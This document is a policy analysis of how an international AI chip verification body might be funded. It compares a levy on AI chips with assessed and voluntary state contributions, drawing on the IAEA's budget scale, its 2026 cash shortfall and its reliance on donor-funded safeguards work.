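# Paying for an International AI Chip Verification Body: Chip Levies Compared with State Contributions

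## What a chip verification body would do and how such bodies are paid for

An AI chip verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement limiting AI chips or their use. No such organisation exists. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which carries out inspections and accounting checks, known as safeguards, to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The IAEA's member states pay for that work, mostly through compulsory contributions. A chip verification body could also rely on state contributions, or it could draw on a levy on AI chips.

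A global AI body became a political issue in 2026. In May OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed one led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hallas (2026) wrote in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States abstained, and saw a resemblance between the call and a global body Anthropic had proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying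 compliance. Verifiers could start with chips, because they are physical objects that very few firms can make.

### AI chips and the firms that make them

AI chips are specialised processors for training and running large AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do large numbers of simple calculations at once. The largest AI systems need thousands of AI chips working together for months.

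Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that sits beside the logic, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible. But China also has an emerging supply chain of its own, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

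### Why a production limit creates money to tax

A fabrication cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much computing power in chips, firms may make each year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council may set a cap so that no state can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead, though the cap should still allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth. Most proposals don't include a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six track production, but only two cap it.

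A cap matters for funding because it makes chips scarce. Suppose that firms can profitably sell a chip for $30,000, and that buyers would take ten million a year at that price. A cap of six million leaves four million orders unfilled. Buyers bid against each other until only six million purchases are still worth making, say at $45,000. The cost of making a chip has not changed, so each one now brings in $15,000 more than before, or $90 billion over the year. (Only the starting price has any tie to the market: 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly $31,000 each. The other numbers are invented.)

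Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent. Without a levy, it goes to whoever sells the chips. A levy smaller than the rent could take part of it without reducing output, since the cap already fixes how many chips firms make. Buyers would not pay more either, because they have already bid the price up to the highest level at which all six million chips sell.

All of this depends on the cap binding. The draft by Scher and colleagues also bans the largest training runs and restricts AI research, which would remove much of the demand for chips. If buyers then wanted fewer chips than the cap allowed, the price would not rise and there would be no rent to tax. A levy could still raise money, but the money would come from ordinary profits or higher prices.

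A charge on restricted chip sales already exists. In 2025 the US government banned the sale of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the two companies then agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales there. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, considers the deal effectively an export tax, and one that appears to be unconstitutional. The money goes to a national government and does not fund inspectors, but both firms preferred giving up part of their revenue to losing the market.

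### The body's tasks, in order

A verification body would have up to five jobs, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Count the chips as they leave the factories. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins with the fabrication of logic and memory and follows the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips until they can.

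2. Keep a registry. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would list every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving its location and the type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would take 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction.

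3. Confirm that the chips are where their owners declared them to be. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a think tank's guide to enforcing American export controls, calls this end-location verification. It is mostly a matter of access and travel. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, and would let the body order states to gather their chips into fewer sites.

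4. Look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI found the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably pick out sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. If the count at the factories holds, this search is needed mainly at the start, because no new chips can slip away afterwards.

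5. Check what the chips are doing. Only stricter agreements need this. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and requires approval for runs above 10^22, so somebody has to tell forbidden training from the permitted running of existing models. The possible tools include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power meters, devices on the chip itself, and repeating a declared computation to see whether the result matches.

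The fifth job is by far the least ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six separate ways of checking compliance and expect states to be able to verify it eventually. They also warn that, until there is substantial further research, a determined state could probably get around the methods that rely on devices in or beside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that international proposals in general depend on metering and privacy-preserving checks that do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. Until they do, staff on site have to do the checking instead, so an agreement that only counts and locates chips needs far fewer staff than one that controls their use.

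The body's budget also depends on who does the checking. Scher and colleagues would centralise only a few functions and expect the United States and China to run their own verification efforts as well, so much of the cost would fall on national intelligence and law-enforcement budgets rather than the body's.

### Three sources of money

International organisations draw income from assessed contributions, which member states must pay under an agreed scale; from extrabudgetary contributions, which are voluntary and often tied to a purpose the donor chooses; and from levies or fees. One organisation can use all of them. A treaty clause reproduced by IPPT, a collection of intellectual-property law, lists state contributions, charges for services and gifts as income for a single budget. A chip levy would differ from a charge for services because firms would owe it whether or not they had requested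 a service.

With any of these sources it helps to ask separately who pays, who sets the amount and who controls the spending.

| Source | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who controls spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Member states | The members, through a scale and a budget vote | The organ that adopts the budget |
| Extrabudgetary contribution | Any willing donor, often a state | The donor | Often the donor, by restricting the purpose |
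| Chip levy or fee | Makers, sellers or owners of AI chips | Whoever fixes the rate, though the yield also depends on how many chips there are to charge | Whoever controls the fund |

States do not always pay the contributions they owe. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, assigns the United States 22 percent of its members' contributions and China about 15 percent. According to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025), at the end of 2025 China owed nothing and the United States owed $90.3 million plus €58.3 million. Most of the US debt was for that year's contributions.

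A levy changes who pays but need not change anything else. If governments vote every year on the levy's rate and the body's budget, they keep as much control over the inspectors as they have under assessed contributions, even though the money comes from Nvidia's customers or shareholders. Whether a levy makes inspectors more independent depends largely on the last two columns of the table.

### What existing proposals say about funding

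Scher and colleagues address funding in one sentence of Article III. Members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the Council sets. The Council also adopts the budget. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus.

Two governments would pay the body's entire regular budget, decide how much to pay and control how the body spends it. They would also be the main subjects of its inspections. Other states would have no vote on the budget. The arrangement is simple, and the body would not have to chase small unpaid contributions from a hundred states. But either government could block an increase by withholding its consent, and if the two split the bill evenly, one refusal to pay would remove half the income. Article III has no fallback for a year in which they cannot agree on a budget.

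A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would spread the burden more widely by having every party pay on a scale derived from the United Nations' own. An Executive Council of 15 states would set a floor and a ceiling for the contributions, and a conference of all the parties would adopt the budget, with one vote each. A majority of small payers could thus approve spending that a few large ones would mostly have to finance, a familiar source of friction in the UN system. The draft also allows voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping states build expertise, but it does not list inspections among the purposes.

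Much of the other writing does not discuss funding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 under the headings of risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and five related processes, from building scientific consensus to verification and incentives, but funding is not one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave institutional design out of their comparison. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that states be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. An agency with that power could also make imports conditional on payment.

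No proposal for an international AI agency published by December 2026 appears to choose a levy on chips. The closest is *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter of June 2026 addressed to two Anthropic authors. It asks Anthropic to put up about $1 billion, to be held in escrow until a set number of other contributors had joined, and would make a financial contribution a condition of recognised standing as a frontier developer. This condition has some of the compulsion of a levy, but it falls on the companies that build AI models, and the letter gives no rate or base for calculating what each would owe. The letter also says that broad contribution makes dominance by a single donor structurally impossible. That claim is too strong, because there are only a few companies at the frontier and one of them would have paid in the first billion.

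Industry funding comes up more readily in national debates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared a proposed American AI watchdog to Finra, the regulator that US brokerage firms pay for, according to Claims Journal (2026), which added that the funding of the government's own planned agency was unclear. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, but the aim is to soften AI's economic effects. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the argument for a chip levy. They argue that a tax on the AI sector would give overseers a steady income, and that governments could introduce one quickly because they already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes. Their examples are American. An international body has no tax office, so it would have to rely on states to collect a levy, and the firms at the supply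 chain's tightest bottlenecks are all based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

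## How the IAEA charges its members and why its safeguards budget does not grow

Governments, not nuclear power companies, pay for IAEA inspections. Article XIV of the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, divides the agency's spending into two categories. The first is administrative expenses, which include the cost of safeguards and are shared by all member states. The General Conference, their yearly meeting, sets each state's share, guided by the principles the United Nations uses for its own budget. The second covers materials, services, equipment and facilities that the agency supplies to particular members. The Board of Governors, a council of 35 states, sets charges for these that are meant to cover their cost.

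The IAEA can charge a state for things the state receives, but generally not for inspecting it. As an exception, Article XIV requires the Board to subtract from the safeguards bill whatever the agency can recover under its agreements with the parties it inspects. According to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA expects to recover about €1.5 million this way in 2026, less than 1 percent of what safeguards cost. A treaty that copied the Statute would give a chip levy no legal basis, so its drafters would have to add one.

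### From the UN scale to one country's bill

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. Interest and travel rebates cover €3.1 million, and member states owe the remaining €439.0 million. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows how the agency divides that sum among 180 members.

The agency first splits the money by purpose. Safeguards take €172.4 million. The other €266.6 million pays for everything else, including nuclear safety, research, administration and the management of technical cooperation, which is the IAEA's aid programme for developing countries. (Both figures add dollars to euros one for one, which is a bookkeeping convention. The agency bills each member partly in dollars because it spends some of its money in dollars.)

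Next, every member gets a base rate, which starts from its rate on the UN's scale for 2025. The United States, the largest payer, pays 22 percent at the UN but 25 percent at the IAEA. The 21 members on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 percent stay there. Together these fixed rates come to 25.021 percent, which leaves 74.979 percent for everyone else. But everyone else's UN rates add up to 77.944 percent, so the agency multiplies each of them by a coefficient:

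74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.9619599

A state that pays 4 percent at the UN therefore pays about 3.85 percent at the IAEA. Nearly every member except the United States pays about 4 percent less than at the UN, mainly because the United States pays three percentage points more. The IAEA describes the coefficient as compensation for differences in membership between the two organisations, but those differences have very little effect on it. If the top rate had stayed at 22 percent, the coefficient would have been 1.0004.

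For the €266.6 million of work other than safeguards, each state pays its base rate times that sum. Safeguards bills are calculated differently because poorer members used to get partial relief from these costs, known as shielding, while richer members made up the difference. The agency began to phase this out in 2006. It sorted the shielded states into four categories, with phase-outs lasting 7, 12, 17 and 25 years, and the first three have ended. Only Category 4 still gets a discount. In 2026 its members pay for safeguards at 88 percent of their base rates, and 32 "unshielded" states cover the shortfall in proportion to their own base rates. If Category 4 follows the same timetable as the others, its discount will disappear in 2032.

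The table shows the US bill for 2026 and, for contrast, the bill of a hypothetical Category 4 state with a base rate of 1 percent. The shortfall depends on Category 4's share of the scale. The table uses assumed shares of 20 percent for Category 4 and 70 percent for the unshielded states. The shortfall is then 12 percent of 20 percent of €172.4 million, or €4.1 million, and the United States pays 25/70 of it.

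| | United States (base rate 25%) | Imaginary Category 4 state (base rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | €66.64 million | €2.67 million |
| Safeguards at the full base rate | €43.10 million | €1.72 million |
| Effect of shielding | +€1.48 million | −€0.21 million |
| Total | €111.22 million | €4.18 million |

Other plausible assumptions would change the US total by about a million euros. Shielding now cuts the poorer state's bill by only about 5 percent.

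A chip verification body could use this scale to avoid negotiating 180 separate shares. But the scale does not depend on how many AI chips a state makes or owns. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, is not a UN member and has no rate.

### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

The scale sets each state's share of the budget. Members negotiate the total separately, and the largest contributors have limited its growth for decades. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) traces this policy to the Geneva Group, an alliance of the main Western contributors to the UN system that began consulting in the 1960s to hold down costs as the organisations took in new members. In the 1980s the group started to press for zero real growth, under which a budget rises only as fast as prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, under which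 the budget stays the same in cash terms even as prices rise.

In the single round of talks on the IAEA's current budget, the agency's staff proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027. They put the necessary price adjustment at 3.8 percent a year, using a forecast of consumer prices in the euro area and a correction factor of 1.8 percent. The members settled on zero nominal growth instead.

| Year | Budget with the 3.8% adjustment | Budget at zero nominal growth | Forgone |
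|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €442.1 million | €442.1 million | 0 |
| 2026 | €458.9 million | €442.1 million | €16.8 million |
| 2027 | €476.3 million | €442.1 million | €34.2 million |

The two gaps total €51.0 million, which matches the IAEA's figure for the reduction. The second gap is twice the first because the increase that members refused in 2026 is also missing from the 2027 base. By 2027, purchasing power falls to 1 ÷ 1.038², or 92.8 percent, of its 2025 level, so the €172.4 million for safeguards will buy what €160.0 million bought in 2025.

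The 7 percent loss depends on the agency's own measure of its costs. Without the correction factor, the adjustment would be about 2 percent a year and the two-year loss about 4 percent. The loss compounds in either case, and if costs rose 3.8 percent a year, ten years of zero nominal growth would remove almost a third of what the budget can buy.

A budget that does not grow affects staff first. Salaries and benefits take €324.1 million, or 74 percent of the operating budget, and the Director General has set a ceiling of 75 percent. If pay rose by 3.8 percent in one year while the budget stayed the same, staff costs would grow by €12.3 million and reach 77 percent, so the agency would have to cut posts or exceed its ceiling. If it kept every post, the money would have to come out of the remaining €112 million, which covers inspectors' travel and equipment among other things. The agency has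 found savings of €4.4 million for the two years together, less than a tenth of what it is losing.

Meanwhile, the IAEA's duties are growing. Twenty countries have joined in the past decade, and the IAEA says it applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities. It is also preparing to inspect a large fuel plant in Japan and underground stores for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden. Its safeguards agreements oblige it to do this work. Yet its operating budget for verification is €171,419,868 in 2026, the same as in 2025. The only change within that budget is a transfer of €177,586 from other verification work to safeguards. Members leave more than €50 million of further verification work to be funded by voluntary donations.

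Many governments that vote for these budgets think they are too small. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that successive years of zero nominal growth are real cuts, which the agency cannot sustain without harming its programmes, and that safeguards would probably need more money. It still supported the 2027 draft "in the spirit of consensus". Under the Statute a budget needs a two-thirds majority, so the other members could in principle outvote the biggest contributors. But they could not force those contributors to pay, and a larger budget would be of little use if a quarter of it went unpaid.

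### The cash crisis of 2026

In 2026 members did not pay a large part of the frozen budget on time. Contributions are due on 1 January or thirty days after the Director General requests them, whichever is later, but many members pay months late. The agency ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024, when it collected 97 percent of that year's contributions. At the end of 2024 members owed €48.8 million, including debts from earlier years, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025).

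By November 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi was describing a serious cash shortage, according to an EU statement to the Board (EU 2025). Every EU member had paid in full. The 2025 accounts then showed €124.2 million in unpaid contributions, two and a half times the previous year's figure. The EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented and put the debt at nearly a third of the year's assessment, though the share is closer to 28 percent. The €75 million increase is smaller than the United States' bill for one year, so a single large payer could account for all of it.

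In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. He also warned that without significant payments it would be unable to meet its legal obligations. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's statement at the same meeting, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

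Many of the states that had not paid owed very little. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together account for about 45 percent of the budget. The assessment scale gives a similar figure. China's rate at the FAO, which uses a very similar scale, is 20.006 percent, and the IAEA's coefficient would lower that to a little over 19. Adding the US rate of 25 percent gives more than 44 percent before any adjustment for shielding. If every other member paid on 1 January and these two paid nothing, the money would run out in the second half of July.

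The FAO publishes what each of its large contributors has paid. Its figures show that neither China nor the United States had paid anything for 2026 by the end of May. By the end of August, China had paid its whole euro bill of €39.7 million and $34.8 million of its dollar bill, and owed another $22.4 million. The United States had still paid nothing for 2026 and none of its debt from 2025. Britain had also paid nothing for 2026. If China and the United States treat the IAEA in the same way, a reserve could cover the months until China pays, but a missing US payment would leave the budget short.

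The IAEA's reserve for such gaps, the Working Capital Fund, is too small to cover either. The agency's staff have proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, and the EU supports this. That would cover one month of spending, but the annual US contribution alone equals three months. The agency had €931.4 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024, but that total includes money for technical cooperation and donors' own projects, which it can't simply spend on inspectors' salaries.

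The agency kept working past mid-August. On 9 September Carlson and Tilemann wrote that inspections were continuing at Iran's Bushehr power plant, but that the crisis was not over and the two largest contributors were still behind on their payments. In October the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, published *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026), a brief about two leading non-proliferation agencies that the State Department had itself identified as serving American security. As of early December there appears to have been no announcement that the United States or China had cleared its debt to the IAEA.

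The agency's only penalty for not paying is the loss of a member's vote, which the Statute imposes when arrears reach the amount the member owed for the previous two years. For the United States that threshold is roughly €220 million, half of the IAEA's annual budget. A government that always pays a year late never comes near the threshold, and one that does can keep its vote by paying part of what it owes. Carlson and Tilemann say the rule has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. That may be true, but it does not prevent the late payment that led to the warning in June.

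The US debt to the UN shows how the threat of losing a vote works on a member determined not to pay. The US paid the UN nothing in 2025 and owed more than $2 billion to its regular budget by August 2026, according to the Associated Press's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). That month the US began to transfer $725 million. Experts warned that it would have to pay more to avoid losing its vote in January, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report. That threat may have helped bring in some of the money, but only after the UN Secretary-General had warned of "imminent financial collapse".

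A chip verification body with fewer payers would be more exposed to late payments. When the United States and China pay the IAEA late, the other members still supply 55 percent of its budget. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, those two countries would at first fund the whole body. If one of them paid its half share a year late, the body would need a reserve of half its annual budget to keep its inspectors in the field.

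### Restraint, balance and paying on time

The large contributors have a reasonable case for restraint. The 21 members on the minimum rate owe at most €4,390 each for 2026, or about €92,000 in total, and have 21 votes in the General Conference, while the United States owes over €110 million and has one vote. States that pay almost nothing have little reason to vote against new spending, and a fixed budget ceiling protects the states that would pay for it. The ceiling also forces managers to look for savings. Across all its funds, the IAEA's spending on salaries and benefits rose by 14.6 percent in 2024, to €397.0 million, although the agency attributes part of the rise to donor-financed posts and part to a one-off saving the year before. The agency has also promised its former staff health insurance worth €409 million and has set nothing aside for it. Finance ministries that see these figures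 are unlikely to be eager to contribute more. The Trump administration goes further and demands sweeping reforms of the UN in return for American support.

Budget restraint is much easier to defend as a check on one organisation's spending than as a uniform rule, but the Geneva Group applied zero growth across the UN system regardless of what each agency did. The IAEA spent 99.8 percent of its regular budget in 2025. That doesn't prove it spent the money well, but there was almost no surplus to cut. Large contributors also have not always wanted to spend less. Carlson and Tilemann point out that some governments held down the regular budget and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

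Developing countries object to the budget for a different reason. They want the IAEA to spend more on helping them use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy, and they do not want inspections to crowd that out. In February 2026 India's ambassador spoke to the budget committee for the G-77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries. The group noted that the 2027 draft meant a second reduction of 3.8 percent and said that this must not set a precedent. It asked for a budget that reflects the "equal importance" of peaceful uses, safety and safeguards, and for money saved on staff to go to technical cooperation. As a member of the group, China is asking for a better-funded agency, but it pays its own share late.

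Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) made the complaint more sharply in July, accusing the agency of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" that takes most of its regular budget. The claim is wrong, since safeguards take 39 percent, and Iran has an obvious interest in fewer inspections. But the mission is right that technical cooperation depends on donations. The IAEA expects €129.1 million for the programme in 2026, nearly all of it voluntary. The regular budget's spending on technical cooperation goes mainly to the staff who manage it. A developing country that joined for technical cooperation can fairly ask why inspections should have a guaranteed income when that programme does not.

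This demand makes inspections more expensive for the large contributors. If members kept the present balance between safeguards and everything else, each extra euro for safeguards would require another €1.55 for other work. The United States, whose share is 25 percent, would then pay 64 cents for each added euro of inspection instead of 25. A body that only verified limits on AI chips would have no other work to fund alongside inspections, but it would also have less to offer states that own few chips and gain little from inspections. It would still want those states as members, because otherwise chips could be sent there undetected.

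Carlson and Tilemann think the simple first step is for the major contributors to pay in full and on time, as Japan, South Korea and Australia do. They call the present delays "bullying behaviour" that may give the two countries undue influence over the agency's priorities. Their case is strong, since the payments are a legal obligation and the states that pay promptly are in effect covering for those that don't. But an appeal to duty won't persuade a government that withholds money on purpose, and prompt payment would not increase the agreed budget. To increase it, Carlson and Tilemann want members to give up uniform zero growth and judge what the IAEA needs on its merits, which would require the agreement of the states that would pay most of the increase.

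## What dependence on voluntary contributions does to inspection

Members have frozen the IAEA's regular budget, so the agency asks donors to pay for part of its inspection work. According to the IAEA, its verification programme needs €223.7 million in 2026. The agency lists €51.3 million of that, or 23 percent, as "unfunded", meaning that the regular budget does not cover it and the agency will seek extrabudgetary contributions, which donors may not have promised.

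| Verification in 2026 | Regular budget | Unfunded | Unfunded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | €171.4 million | €40.2 million | 19% |
| Capital investment | €1.0 million | €11.1 million | 92% |
| Total | €172.4 million | €51.3 million | 23% |

In most countries the regular budget pays the full cost of inspections, but the agency asks donors to help pay for the things inspectors depend on. It wants €7.5 million for supplying instruments, a quarter of the cost, and €3.4 million for analysing samples, about a fifth of the cost. Donors are also meant to provide more than a third of the money for analysing satellite images and almost four-fifths for training member states' own nuclear accountants.

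Inspections in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are an exception. These states open selected sites voluntarily, and the agency relies on donors for €1.4 million of the €2.9 million cost. In one of the agency's three inspection divisions, the regular budget provides nothing for this work. This saving is defensible under a treaty that lets those five states keep their weapons. A chip agreement would need to prioritise inspections in the most powerful states, because they would own most of the chips.

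Voluntary contributions change a good deal from year to year. The IAEA received €248.4 million in voluntary cash for all its work in 2024, down from €280.3 million in 2023. Its Extrabudgetary Programme Fund, which takes donations for work other than technical cooperation, fell by 24 percent, from €157.7 million to €120.4 million. The fund pays for nuclear security, safety and laboratories as well as safeguards, so donors gave at most €120.4 million in cash for safeguards in 2024. Carlson and Tilemann single out the United States, a major donor for many years, and China, which has become a significant donor more recently.

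For 2026 the agency is seeking €187.6 million from donors for all its programmes except technical cooperation. If donors gave as much as in 2024 and spread it evenly, safeguards would get about €33 million of the €51.3 million sought for it. But donors don't spread their money evenly, so the actual figure could be much higher or lower.

The agency has also hired people with this money. The Extrabudgetary Programme Fund spent €68.8 million on salaries and benefits in 2024, 30 percent more than the year before, although donations had fallen. Interest and other income kept the fund in surplus, but those jobs still depend on continued donations.

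### How donors gain influence

Donors usually give money for particular projects. Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, warns that when such gifts make up much of a budget, members lose control of what the organisation does, and its programme becomes the sum of what individual donors choose to support. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that voluntary contributions, unlike compulsory ones, do not fit the traditional idea of states governing an organisation together. A donor to a chip verification body could pay for satellite searches of a rival's territory and give nothing for inspections of data centres at home.

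The UN's early voluntary funds did not allow donors to restrict their gifts. Then countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes, and from the 1960s the UN changed its rules to accept it, according to Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*. Those countries did not plan to take decisions away from the members as a whole, but some forty years later restricted gifts had become the dominant kind.

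Donors can also threaten to stop paying. In 2016 the UN put the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on a public list of forces that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN counterterrorism and relief programmes, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. Ban publicly admitted that he did so because millions of other children would have suffered if countries had withdrawn their money.

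The threatened money paid for other programmes, not for the list, so even a fully protected monitoring budget would have left Ban with the same choice. A body that only verified chip limits would have fewer programmes whose funding a donor could threaten, although the same governments would still be funding other parts of the UN.

An organisation that depends on voluntary contributions can still criticise governments. The UN human rights office got 63 percent of its $179 million budget from such contributions in 2019, and its head criticises governments frequently. The World Health Organization (WHO), which gets more than 80 percent of its money this way, reports on countries' compliance with its disease-outbreak rules without naming them. Daugirdas thinks the funding may help to explain WHO's caution. The difference probably also arises because criticising governments is an essential part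 of the human rights chief's job. A chip verification body would need an equally clear duty to name violators.

The risk that donors will leave has grown. *Beyond Trump* (The Global Observatory, 2026) describes how the Trump administration's decision to withhold voluntary funding from much of the UN system caused a major financial crisis and led WHO and other bodies to shrink. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, points out that an AI body could hardly avoid upsetting its members, since any decision that seemed to favour the United States would anger China, and vice versa.

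Fundraising also takes up staff time, because employees have to find donors, stay on good terms with them and report on each gift. The IAEA counts finding sustainable funding among the main challenges of its verification programme, alongside problems such as inspecting new types of nuclear plant. The project that plans this fundraising and coordinates the agency's partnerships relies on donors for 63 percent of its budget.

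Organisations that depend on short-term funding also tend to hire people on short-term contracts. About 45 percent of workers at UN organisations had non-staff contracts, according to a 2012 UN review cited by Daugirdas, and these workers often outnumber regular staff in organisations that rely heavily on voluntary funding. Many leave before they have learned, or passed on, the informal rules that protect an organisation from its donors.

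Some donors give equipment, buildings or people instead of cash. Most of the €10.2 million in gifts that the IAEA recorded in 2024 was the use of premises in Austria and Monaco, which gives donors little influence over inspections. Lent experts are a more serious concern because their careers may still depend on the government that sent them, as the UN found with seconded inspectors in Iraq. Cash can have a similar effect, as when states have given WHO money on condition that it hire their nationals to carry out the project. A chip verification body would find such offers especially tempting because few firms and countries have people who know how the most advanced chips work.

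### Paying to monitor the Iran deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the IAEA checked that it kept to them. Few inspection tasks have mattered more to the major powers, yet the agency's Board authorised the work in August 2015 "subject to the availability of funds".

The IAEA's *September 2025 Board Report* (2025) put the cost of monitoring the Iran nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year, including work under Iran's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. Donors paid €4.6 million of this, or 44 percent. For monitoring the deal alone, the agency's 2026 budget provides €2.3 million and leaves €4.6 million, or two-thirds, to donors. By contrast, the regular budget covers the whole €10.5 million cost of ordinary safeguards in Iran.

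The agency had been monitoring the deal since January 2016, but at the end of August 2025 it had enough pledges to continue only until the end of January 2026. Such short-term funding makes planning hard, because an inspector's contract or a new set of instruments has to last much longer than five months.

The agency halted its verification in Iran when Israel began its attacks in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025), not because it ran short of money. By November, UN sanctions had returned and the Board was giving the agency a new reporting mandate, according to the *U.S. Statement* on the resolution. The deal shows that donors can sustain an inspection task for almost a decade when powerful governments badly want the results, but also how little security the inspectors had during that time. An inspected state can more easily dismiss a critical report if its rivals paid for the work.

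### The climate secretariat's unfinished registry

Donors have been much less generous with the duller task of administering Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emission reductions. The UN climate secretariat must provide a registry and a database for these trades, check countries' reports for inconsistencies and organise expert reviews. A chip body would do similar work with its own registry and states' declarations of their chips.

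Until 2026 this work depended entirely on voluntary contributions. UNFCCC's *Options for funding the activities related to the infrastructure and processes* (2026) records what happened:

| Period | Approved budget | Money available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | €7.6 million | €0.7 million | 9% |
| 2024–2025 | €8.1 million | €1.9 million | 23% |

Countries gave even less than these figures suggest. Of the €2.6 million available over the four years, €1.0 million was left over from an earlier scheme for carbon projects, so only €1.6 million came from governments. The secretariat could not finish the system and had to move the remaining work into its 2026–2027 budget. Meanwhile, the parties, who had approved the budgets, asked the secretariat to work faster.

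Governments could easily have afforded the bill. Operating and maintaining the system should cost €7.2 million over 2026–2027. If the 177 parties that might use it split this equally, each would owe €40,814 for the two years. If contributions followed a scale based on the UN's, China would pay €1.6 million and the smallest countries €72 each. But when payment is voluntary, every government can wait for the others to pay, and a registry gives none of them a strong reason to pay first.

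From 2026 some of the money comes from the secretariat's core budget. The secretariat rates core funding as high in stability and voluntary funding as low. It also gives usage-based fees a low rating, because income would rise and fall while costs stayed about the same. A levy on newly made chips would have the same weakness.

Most of a chip body's work would be more like keeping the climate registry than monitoring the Iran deal. Checking serial numbers and updating records would attract few donors, whereas a search for a secret data centre in a rival country might attract several. The search would be much less useful without the records, since inspectors would not know which chips were missing.

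### The case for taking the money

Speed is probably the greatest advantage of voluntary money. The IAEA began monitoring the Iran deal about five months after the Board approved the work. Members would have struggled to agree on a larger regular budget in that time. Donors can also respond to an emergency, or to a new technology that nobody foresaw when members adopted the budget.

Some politicians will fund a particular project but not an organisation's general costs. Daugirdas mentions the US senator Mitch McConnell, whose support for WHO's campaign against polio has been traced to his childhood experience of the disease. A ban on all restricted gifts would lose such money, and governments would not necessarily put it into the regular budget instead.

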